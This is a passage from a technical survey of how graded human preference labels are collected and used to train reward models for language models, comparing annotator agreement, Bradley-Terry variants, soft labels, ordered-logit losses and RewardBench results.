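Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected graded labels and separate ratings for the same answers. Their vendor, Scale AI, gave each pair to three to five annotators. Each annotator first rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other attributes, then either graded the pair from −3 to +3, with no zero, or marked neither answer as valid. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice.

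They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which divides the average squared difference between two annotators' grades for the same pair by the average expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1.

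| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All valid grades | 0.489 |
| The three most similar grades per pair, without pairs where these span more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose rounded average is 0 | 0.878 |

The second row excludes 10% of the pairs, and the third excludes the 22% with an average of zero. Wang and colleagues call the final agreement strong and note that it is higher than the 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings.

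The increase comes from selecting labels for agreement, so it is weak evidence that the grades are reliable. For example, if five annotators graded a pair −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2, the three most similar grades would be +1, +2 and +2, which average to a rounded label of +2. The two grades favoring the other answer would be dropped, although the average of all five is only 0.4. The spread filter cannot remove a pair with five valid grades. Because the scale has no zero, at least three of the five must fall on the same side, and grades on the same side are never more than two points apart.

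The spread filter can produce a high kappa even from random grades. If three annotators pick among the six grades at random, their kappa is 0. About 28% of their pairs pass the filter, and on those pairs the kappa is 0.83. Dropping the pairs with an average of zero raises it to 0.86. The real annotators' kappa of 0.878 is therefore weak evidence of agreement, although they did agree far more than chance before any filtering, and the spread filter removed few of their pairs.

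The better estimate of the reliability of a single annotator's grade is 0.489. If annotators' errors are independent, the plain mean of three grades, without any selection, has a reliability of about 0.74 by the standard Spearman-Brown formula.

Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs with zero averages because they regarded those labels as low-confidence and thought they could add noise to training. Those pairs also contained information that both methods use, because grades of −1, −1 and +1 are good evidence that two answers are close.

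### Grades against differences in ratings

The same annotators' ratings provide a check on the grades. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preference grade and the difference in helpfulness ratings. 58.0% of slight preferences went with a rating difference of one point, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of three or four. Evenly spaced grades would produce roughly this pattern. However, the annotators rated both answers just before grading the pair, so the two measurements are not independent. If people stretch the top of both scales in the same way, we can't detect it from the correlation.

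The two labels sometimes disagree. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs. A developer who calculates gaps by subtracting ratings would label all of these pairs 0. This happens partly because the scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is a little better. Conversely, annotators had no overall preference in 7.4% of pairs despite a rating difference of at least one point, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreements that averaged out.

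The data also bear on whether errors average to zero. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of the difference was among slight preferences. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may favour whichever answer they read last. If reading order is the cause, it pushes every grade towards the second answer. A reward model that scores each answer alone cannot reproduce this effect, so if the order is random, the effect adds noise without favouring any kind of answer. But if the order depends on which model wrote each answer, the effect biases the grades towards the model whose answers more often come second.

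### Do stronger grades mean firmer preferences?

If people are more consistent about strong preferences than slight ones, agreement rises with preference strength, and the two training methods will tend to order pairs the same way. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer used stored facts about them and the other did not. They rated each pair on a five-step scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Stronger preferences were repeated more often, as expected,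 but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Overall, participants repeated their preference in only 68% of pairs, which suggests that a good deal of the disagreement in preference data may come from the same person judging the same answers differently on different occasions.

Khorasani and colleagues ran a larger check on HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2. They held out one annotator's label, kept only the cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer, and tested whether the held-out label favored that answer too.

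| Average strength among the remaining annotators | Labels set aside | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

These rates are high partly because the test excludes every case where the remaining annotators disagreed with each other. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels are relevant, but that the result does not show that the steps between grades are equal or that each grade corresponds to a particular level of confidence. The pattern also calls for caution because a filter like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would produce it by itself. If three grades may span at most two points and two of them average 2, the third cannot favor the other response. An opposing grade can survive only when the others are both +1 or both −1, which is the row where disagreement appears.

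### People use scales differently

An annotator's grades depend on personal habits as well as on the answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators scored items one at a time on a five-point scale. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs agreed better with the group's ranking, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for those who scored. Personal habits also affected the comparisons, as some annotators never declared a tie and others did so in up to a quarter of cases.

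Subtracting one of an annotator's ratings from another cancels that person's tendency to rate high or low, but not a tendency to spread ratings widely. Someone who rates two answers 1 and 5 reports twice the gap of someone who rates the same answers 2 and 4. If each pair goes to a random annotator, these differences mostly add noise. But if the people who use the extremes label most of the programming questions, the model will learn to predict larger gaps between programs than between essays.

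One response is to use only the order of an annotator's grades. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators per pair each mark a slight or a clear preference. One person's "clear" may be another's "slight", so the method groups comparisons by annotator before ranking them by stated strength. It therefore doesn't assume that annotators use the scale alike or that the steps are equal. *ResponseRank* also tries two other signals. One is agreement among the four annotators, weighted by the strength each marked. The other is response time, which requires no strength question and relies on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is obvious. In MultiPref, the recorded time also includes writing justifications and other annotations, which probably makes the signal noisier.

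A language model can replace the human annotator, so a single judge with consistent habits can label the whole dataset. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged legal answers on criteria such as faithfulness and correctness, and a fixed procedure turned the judgements into preference pairs. Across judges, 91.7% of pairs kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. This is high consistency about which answer was better, but it doesn't show whether the judges would agree on how much better.

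Consistent judges can also share an error. On the pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* where people had a clear preference, a language-model judge predicted their choice 59.6% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. Automatic judges picked the personalised answer much more often than people did. Collecting more labels from such a judge would not remove this bias, and a model trained by gap regression would learn it as part of the quality gap.

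### Scoring one item against comparing two

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether asking people for numbers works better than asking them for comparisons. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 100 workers per task. Each worker was randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to say which of two items had the larger number. To make the results comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted ties as half an error.

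Five of the seven tasks had correct answers. For the other two, on advertising taglines and search results, the error is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other, because there were no correct answers to check against. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), by the same team, reports the experiments again with some different figures.

| Task | 2014: compared | 2014: scored | 2015: compared | 2015: scored |
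|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Comparisons had lower error than scores in all seven tasks in the 2014 version and in six of seven in the 2015 version. The most dramatic 2014 result, the 46% error for city distances, fell to 20% in 2015, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Comparing was also faster in the 2015 figures, where the median worker took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long to score as to compare.

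Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. If they did, comparisons derived from scores would be as accurate as direct comparisons. The experiment is evidence against gap labels that come from subtracting ratings. It did not include a third group of workers who stated how much larger one item was than the other, so it does not measure the noise in direct grades of a pair.

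A less noisy label can still be worse if it carries less information. To test this, the researchers repeatedly sampled five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers, without converting the scores into comparisons.

| Task | Squared error: compared | Squared error: scored | Rank correlation: compared | Rank correlation: scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
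| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores did in all three tasks. They also recovered the values better for distances and piano notes, but the two methods nearly tied on spelling. In the 2015 figures, spelling was the task where scoring added the least noise relative to the error in comparing.

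### A rule that depends only on noise

The two papers also ask, in theory, when comparing is the better choice. There are d items with true qualities w₁ to w_d, and a budget of n judgements spread evenly. A score for item j is

y = w_j + ε, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ_c.

A comparison of items j and k follows Thurstone's model, so it records only the sign of

w_j − w_k + ε, with noise of standard deviation σ.

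The qualities sum to zero and none is larger than B in size. Both B and σ are known, and n is large. The researchers study the minimax error, which is the squared error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. Per item, the 2014 theorem gives

- for scores: σ_c² × d/n
- for comparisons: between 0.0008κ × σ² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)), and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

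The factor d/n appears in every expression, so it cancels when one compares the two approaches. Which is better depends on σ_c, σ and B, not on the number of items or judgements. Collecting more data shrinks both errors but does not change which is smaller. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a small sample with each approach where the truth is known, measuring the noise, and then choosing between them.

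The theorem's bounds are too far apart to give a usable threshold. The largest possible value of κ is 0.25, which makes the upper bound 80σ² × d/n. Even in that most favourable case, the theorem guarantees that comparing is more accurate than scoring only if the noise in scores has a standard deviation at least about nine times that of comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* leaves tighter constants to future work.

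Both papers add a separate result for numeric labels on pairs, the kind of label that gap regression uses. The model is

y = w_j − w_k + ε,

with the whole number recorded instead of its sign. For this model the 2014 paper bounds the error between 0.00013 and 0.68 times σ²d/n, measured over the pairs that people compare. The bounds do not contain B, so wide quality gaps are no harder to estimate than narrow ones. For Bradley-Terry labels, the upper bound is 1.37(e^(B/σ) + e^(−B/σ))⁴ times σ²d/n. That multiplier is about 124 when B equals σ and about 4,400 when B is twice σ. These are guarantees and not typical errors, but they agree with the point from the previous section that votes say little about the size of a large gap.

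The 2015 version shows how the error for numeric pair labels depends on which pairs people compare, using a quantity calculated from the graph of comparisons. Both results assume that the noise averages to zero and is the same size at every gap, and that the scale is unbounded. Grades from −3 to +3 violate the last condition, and neither paper includes an experiment in which people gave numeric pair labels. The experiments therefore don't compare the noise in a human grade with the noise in a human vote on the same pair, which is the comparison that would decide between the two methods.

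### When annotators want different things

Disagreement between annotators can be error around a shared opinion, as assumed so far, or it can reflect a real difference in taste or circumstances. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not in the model's input, such as who the annotator is.

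The paper's example is an assistant that helps students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and find the information slightly distracting, but for the low-income minority it may determine whether they can afford college. If 80% of users prefer the answer without the grant information and 20% prefer the answer with it, Bradley-Terry training scores the answer with it 1.39 lower (log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39), and the assistant learns to leave the information out.

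Averaging strengths can let a large benefit for a few outweigh a small harm to many, but the grading scale limits how large a benefit annotators can report. If the information is worth +10 to the 20% of users who are low-income students and −1 to everyone else, the average is +1.2. On a scale that stops at +3, however, the students can report only +3, so the average falls to −0.2 and gap regression also leaves the information out. On this scale, a minority that gives the top grade outweighs a majority that gives −1 only if it makes up more than a quarter of the annotators.

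With more than two answers, Bradley-Terry training doesn't simply follow the majority on each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it orders answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average probability of beating a randomly chosen answer. The result assumes unlimited data with every pair compared equally often. The reason is visible in the condition for a minimum. For each answer a, the fitted scores must satisfy

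Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, and the right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of answers, so the two orders must match. The proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which does not affect the order.

In an invented example, 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other two answers by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest score. Voting theorists would call A the Condorcet winner because it wins every head-to-head contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select a Condorcet winner among the weaknesses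 that reward models inherit from Borda count. If the dataset compared only A with B, A would score higher, so the result depends on which pairs the developer collects.

Gap regression, by contrast, averages the annotators' grades. If each annotator's grade equals the difference between their own values for the two answers, the average grade is the difference between the average values. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rating regression, which fits separate utilities by least squares, and the same algebra applies to gaps if every pair gets the same mix of annotators. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Choices are enough when the variation between annotators is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, as it might if annotators share one opinion and differ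 only by random slips. The case for strength labels is therefore strongest where some answers divide people much more than others.

A simulation in the same paper has options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the population values an option a above 0.8 at 2a, and the other half values it at zero. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than option 0.75. But its Borda count is 0.50, compared with 0.85 for option 0.75, because half of the population ranks option 0.9 at the bottom. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count.

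Averaging values gives annotators with extreme values more influence than Borda count does. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count equals the average, over annotators, of the percentile at which each one places the answer. A percentile cannot exceed 100 however strongly someone feels, so people with extreme values get little extra influence. Under gap regression, a person who always grades ±3 has three times the influence of one who always grades ±1. The extra weight is right if the first person cares three times as much, but wrong if they just use the ends of every scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention both sides, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

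Both methods also give annotators a reason to misreport. Under Borda count, a person can help a favourite answer by ranking its closest rival last. With grades, they only need to exaggerate. If one of ten annotators reports +3 instead of an honest +1, the average rises by 0.2, while the Bradley-Terry label for the pair doesn't change.

Hidden context can come from the annotators' instructions as well as from the annotators themselves. HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, combines pairs that annotators judged for helpfulness with pairs they judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

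| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had to score each answer without knowing which question the annotators had been answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The distribution is wide when the labels conflict, so a developer can rank answers by a score near the bottom of it. With one form of the model, this cut the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

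## Losses that add preference strength to Bradley-Terry

When annotators grade a pair from −3 to +3, Bradley-Terry training uses only the sign of the grade. Several losses keep the sigmoid but also use the size of the grade, so developers can train on preference strength without switching to squared error. Some give the reward gap a target value, as gap regression does, while others only encourage a wider one.

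In this section's example, an annotator marked A "much better" than B (+3), and the model currently predicts Δ = 1. The plain Bradley-Terry gradient is σ(1) − 1 = −0.27, and it would be the same for a grade of +1.

### A margin inside the sigmoid

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of language models, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons on a four-step scale: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Meta's researchers wanted wider score gaps for stronger preferences, so they subtracted a margin m that depends on the grade:

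−log σ(Δ − m).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. With a margin m, the gradient is σ(Δ − m) − 1. For the example pair with m = 3, this is −0.88, more than three times the gradient without a margin.

With a margin, the gradient starts to shrink at a larger gap. Under plain training, the gradient is −0.5 at a gap of 0. With a margin of 3, it is −0.5 at a gap of 3 and still −0.27 at a gap of 4. The gradient never becomes positive, so a label for A sets no upper limit on the gap, and "slightly better" means "at least slightly better".

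The margin loss implicitly assumes that the true gap, in log-odds, is at least as large as a hand-picked margin. Wang and colleagues designed their loss to avoid this assumption, and Meta, which had used a margin for Llama 2, dropped it for Llama 3.

### A weight outside the logarithm

Scaled Bradley-Terry, the loss that Wang and colleagues proposed, multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference:

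−m log σ(Δ), with m = 1, 2 or 3.

The gradient is m(σ(Δ) − 1), or −0.81 for the example pair. Wang and colleagues point out that this is like showing the model a "much better" pair three times. With several annotators, the minimum is therefore at the logarithm of a weighted vote,

Δ = log(total strength for A / total strength for B),

and the hidden assumption is that one "much better" is worth three votes of "slightly better".

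If all the labels favour A, the weight doesn't limit how large the reward gap can grow either. It only changes which pairs the network fits best when it can't fit them all.

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have nearly the same effect, but their effects differ at other gaps. At Δ = 4, the weighted gradient is only −0.05, because the weight triples a gradient that is already close to zero. The weight also gives labeling mistakes more influence. If the model correctly puts B ahead by 4 and an annotator accidentally marks A "much better", the weighted gradient is −2.95, while the margin's gradient is −1.00 and can never exceed 1 in size.

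### Soft labels

A developer can also convert each grade into a probability p and use it in the loss for a divided vote:

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

Afsharrad and colleagues credit this use of grades to Gunter and colleagues (2024) and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets. The gradient is σ(Δ) − p, which is −0.22 for the example pair. This is weaker than the plain gradient, even though the annotator gave the strongest grade, because the target is 0.95 instead of 1.

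As with a divided vote, the minimum is at the log-odds of p, so every soft label sets a finite target.

| Soft label | Target gap |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 |

This is gap regression under a logistic loss. If Δ is the predicted gap and g is the target gap, the gradient with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − σ(g), compared with Δ − g for half the squared error. Both are zero at Δ = g, but the logistic loss only weakly corrects a model that overshoots a large target gap. On a pair labelled 0.95, the gradient's magnitude never exceeds 0.05 when the model overshoots, but it can approach 0.95 when the model undershoots.

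Someone still has to choose the spacing of the grades. The soft labels are evenly spaced at 0.10, but the target gaps they imply increase by 0.48, 0.64 and 1.21, so the top step is about two and a half times as large as the bottom one. Soft labels also assume that each grade corresponds to a known chance that another annotator would agree. The evidence suggests that these chances are lower than the labels assume. In the repeat judgements described in the previous section, people confirmed only about three quarters of their "much better" choices. *Llama 2* reports that its helpfulness model matched the annotator on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones, but those figures include the model's own errors.

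The losses also handle a label of "about the same" differently. In one loss, the label becomes p = 0.5, which pulls the gap towards 0. Scaled Bradley-Terry would give the pair a weight of 0, which removes it from training.

### Thresholds learned from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels are chosen by hand, without a model of how an annotator arrives at a grade. They instead propose an ordered-logit model, from the same family that Agresti applied to typewriter ribbons, with a neural network computing the scores.

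1. The reward model scores both answers, which gives the gap Δ.
2. Six cut points, ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, divide the number line into seven intervals, one for each grade. Grade 0 covers the interval from ζ₋₁ to ζ₁, and grade +3 covers everything above ζ₃.
3. The annotator perceives the gap with some logistic noise and reports the grade of the interval where the perceived gap falls.
4. The probability of a grade is therefore σ(upper cut − Δ) − σ(lower cut − Δ). For the two outermost grades, the missing cut is at plus or minus infinity.
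5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the annotator gave. Training adjusts the network and the cut points together.

For example, suppose the cuts are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. At Δ = 1 the probabilities are:

| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 11.9% |

With a gap of 1, grade +2 is slightly more likely than +1 because the interval for +2 is wider, even though the gap lies in the interval for +1.

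The gradient simplifies to

P(a grade above the label) − P(a grade below the label).

For the label +3, no grade is higher and 88.1% of the probability is on lower grades, so the gradient is −0.88, the same as with a margin of 3. The probability of the top grade is σ(Δ − ζ₃), so its ordered-logit loss is the margin loss with a margin learned from the data. The two losses differ for the grades in between, where the margin loss uses the probability of at least the labeled grade and ordered logit uses the probability of exactly that grade. If the label were +1, the probabilities above and below it would both be 38% at Δ = 1, and the gradient would be zero. Each of the five inner grades has a finite target at the midpoint of its interval, while the two outer grades have no finite target.

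The top grade is open-ended, so the ceiling problem from the previous section disappears. Three labels of +3 among A, B and C don't conflict, because gaps of 4, 4 and 8 all lie above the top cut.

Ordered logit requires the grades to be ordered but not equally spaced, since training can set the cutoffs between grades at any distance from one another. It still assumes that all annotators use the same cutoffs and that the noise is equally large for every pair.

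#### Why the scale can run away

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that sometimes no finite scores and cuts minimize the loss. This happens when every gap in the training data already lies in the interval for its label. Multiplying all scores and cuts by the same number greater than 1 then keeps every gap in its interval but makes the noise smaller by comparison, so the loss falls. In the example, a gap of 1 between cuts of 0.5 and 1.5 gives the label +1 a probability of 24.5%. Multiplying by 4 makes the gap 4 and the cuts 2 and 6, which raises the probability to 76.2%. Multiplying the original values by 10 raises it to 98.7%.

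Pairs in the wrong interval would stop this growth, because their loss rises roughly in proportion to the scale. But a large network can fit nearly all of its training labels, especially after many passes over the data. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes instead of the usual one. In their run without a correction, the cuts grew throughout training, and the outermost cuts grew most.

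The correction adds λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss. With λ = 1, the cut points settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they jumped between stable phases, and the researchers excluded checkpoints saved during those jumps because the scores were unreliable.

The scores also stabilised in the runs with a penalty, but the penalty applies only to the cuts. It fixes the targets for the inner grades, while the loss on a pair labelled +3 keeps falling as the gap grows. The size of the scores depends partly on λ, so a gap of 2 may not mean the same thing in different training runs.

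#### Why the cuts should be symmetric

Swapping the two answers turns Δ into −Δ and a grade of +3 into −3. If annotators label symmetrically, the probability of +3 at Δ must equal the probability of −3 at −Δ:

σ(Δ − ζ₃) = σ(ζ₋₃ + Δ).

The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so this holds at every Δ only if ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃. The same argument then applies to each remaining grade, working inwards, which leaves three cuts to learn instead of six.

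Afsharrad and colleagues also tried separate cuts for each side, to allow for biases such as giving criticism more readily than praise. But "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same judgement, so any asymmetry must come from the answers' positions. For example, if annotators favour whichever answer they read second, all six cuts shift in the same direction, and separate cuts can account for that shift. Symmetric cuts usually did better in their tests.

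#### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also adapted a loss that has no model of the annotator behind it. For each of the six cuts, the all-threshold loss adds a logistic penalty if the gap is on the wrong side or only just on the right side. For the label +3, Δ should be above all of them, so the loss is the sum of −log σ(Δ − ζ) over the six cuts. (The paper's general formula shifts the cuts by one place for positive grades, which gives 0 and +1 the same loss. The version here follows the intervals above.)

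Its gradient has a simple form:

expected grade − label,

where the expected grade is the average under the ordered-logit probabilities. At Δ = 1 this average is 0.84, so the gradient for the label +3 is −2.16, close to the −2 of half the squared error. Once the cuts are fixed, the all-threshold loss uses the annotators' grades only through their average, as gap regression does. It therefore counts a step from +1 to +2 as much as a step from +2 to +3, wherever the cuts are.

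### The same votes under every loss

The two pairs of answers from the section on what each loss estimates show how much these choices matter. Pair 1 had nine grades of +1 and one of −1, and pair 2 had seven of +3 and three of −1. For each pair, the table gives the gap that minimizes the average loss, using margins and weights of 1 and 3, soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95, and the example cuts.

| Loss | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
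|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Margin | 3.10 | 3.31 |
| Weight | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Soft label | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Ordered logit | 0.83 | 3.34 |
| All-threshold | 0.95 | 2.31 |
| Gap regression | 0.80 | 1.80 |

Weighting brings pair 2's predicted gap most of the way up to pair 1's but does not reverse their order, although a weight of 4 for "much better" would. Adding a margin makes both gaps large, because each vote for A pushes A's lead beyond that vote's margin, but it leaves the two gaps nearly equal. The remaining losses give pair 2 a clearly or slightly larger gap than pair 1, as gap regression does.

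### When a grade stands for a share of people

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, provide a theory for soft labels. Each grade is a number Z between 0 and 1, and the theory makes one assumption about it:

average of Z over annotators = share of the population that prefers A.

No single annotator has to know what share of people prefer A. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were far off, but their average was within a pound of the actual weight. If 80% of people prefer A and the options are 0, 0.5 and 1, the assumption holds when the answers average 0.8, for example when 60% of annotators answer 1 and 40% answer 0.5. Plain win/loss labels also satisfy it, with 80% answering 1 and 20% answering 0.

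The soft-label loss is linear in Z, so with unlimited data every scale that meets the assumption leads to the same scores. A finer scale helps by reducing noise. In the example, the variance of one label is 0.16 with two options and 0.06 with three.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The complexity with graded labels is at most what it is with binary labels, and at least what it would be if every label were the true share.

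The proof replaces a graded label, say 0.8, with a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability 0.8. The average doesn't change, so a binary label is a graded label with extra noise, and extra noise can only give the models more to fit. The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit of graded labels is, and it could be zero.

The assumption is hard to meet when annotators grade strength. On pair 1, 90% of annotators prefer A, but because each of them finds A only slightly better, the soft labels average 0.70. The annotators correctly graded how much better A is, but the theory requires labels that estimate how many people would prefer A. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. Labels collected this way would estimate the Bradley-Terry log-odds with less noise but would no longer record strength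 of preference.

The assumption also depends on the scale's range. If the highest soft label is 0.95, labels cannot average 0.99, so the assumption fails on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

Finer labels improved accuracy in the experiments, but another reward model generated those labels in a way that made the assumption true. The experiments therefore test the theorem's prediction but don't show whether human grades satisfy the assumption.

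Liu and colleagues also argue against threshold models. They say that a reward model does not need to predict how often annotators will declare a tie, and that each additional grade adds a threshold to tune. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds instead of tuning them, but they then have to tune λ, whose best value varied between 0.1 and 5 across models and datasets.

### Predicting a distribution of quality

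Ordered logit cannot represent a split among annotators. On pair 2, its best fit gives the grade −1 a probability of about 1%, although 30% of the annotators chose it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a model that can in principle represent such a split, because it predicts a distribution of quality for each answer.

The model has no new output layer. Its prompt asks for a rating of the answer, and the developer reads off the probabilities that the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token. Rescaled to sum to 1, these form the distribution. For a preference pair, the probability that A wins is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from B's:

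P(A preferred to B) = Σₛ P(A's rating = s) × P(B's rating < s).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer that won, so it needs only win/loss labels. An answer's reward is its expected rating, which lies between 1 and 9 and is calculated as if the nine ratings were evenly spaced.

An answer that divides people might have a 70% chance of being rated 8 and a 30% chance of being rated 4. It would win 70% of comparisons with an answer that is always rated 5. It would win just as often if the higher rating were 6 instead of 8, so win/loss labels on that pair can't distinguish the two cases. Only comparisons with other answers, or additional labels, can determine the shape of the distribution of ratings.

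The same is true of the size of the gap. Adding probability to a rating s for the winner reduces the loss in proportion to the chance that the loser's rating is below s. This pushes the winner towards 9 and the loser towards 1 while the two distributions overlap, but the push disappears once they no longer do. The loss is zero when the winner is certain to be rated 6 and the loser 5, and also when they are certain to be rated 9 and 1, although the expected gaps are 1 and 8.

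The paper adds a procedure called region flooding tuning to tie the ratings to actual quality. Annotators mark each answer as bad, normal or good, which correspond to ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. A simple version of the loss counts only the probability in the correct regions. If the winner is good and the loser is bad, this loss does not favor rating the winner 9 over rating it 7. The final version widens the counted area of rating combinations into a triangle, which restores the push towards the ends of the scale.

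Experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers to test the result. Without the quality labels, a 32-billion-parameter model generally rated the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5. With the labels, it rated the good answers between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3.

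## Controlled comparisons of trained reward models

Three studies train reward models with different losses on the same family of human-labelled data and compare them on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse answer, in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat (a great answer against a merely good one), safety (refusing or complying with an unsafe request) and reasoning (correct or incorrect solutions in maths and code). The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories, so random guessing scores about 50%.

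### A matched comparison at 70 billion parameters

To compare losses on matched data, Wang and colleagues collected grades for answers that already had ratings. Every model was based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The rating-regression models learned from the separate ratings, either for helpfulness alone or for all five attributes. The Bradley-Terry models learned from 6,766 graded pairs, and four of them started from the weights of the helpfulness regression model rather than directly from Llama.

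| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Rating regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
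| Plain, after regression | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin, after regression | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Scaled, after regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Scaled, after regression, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

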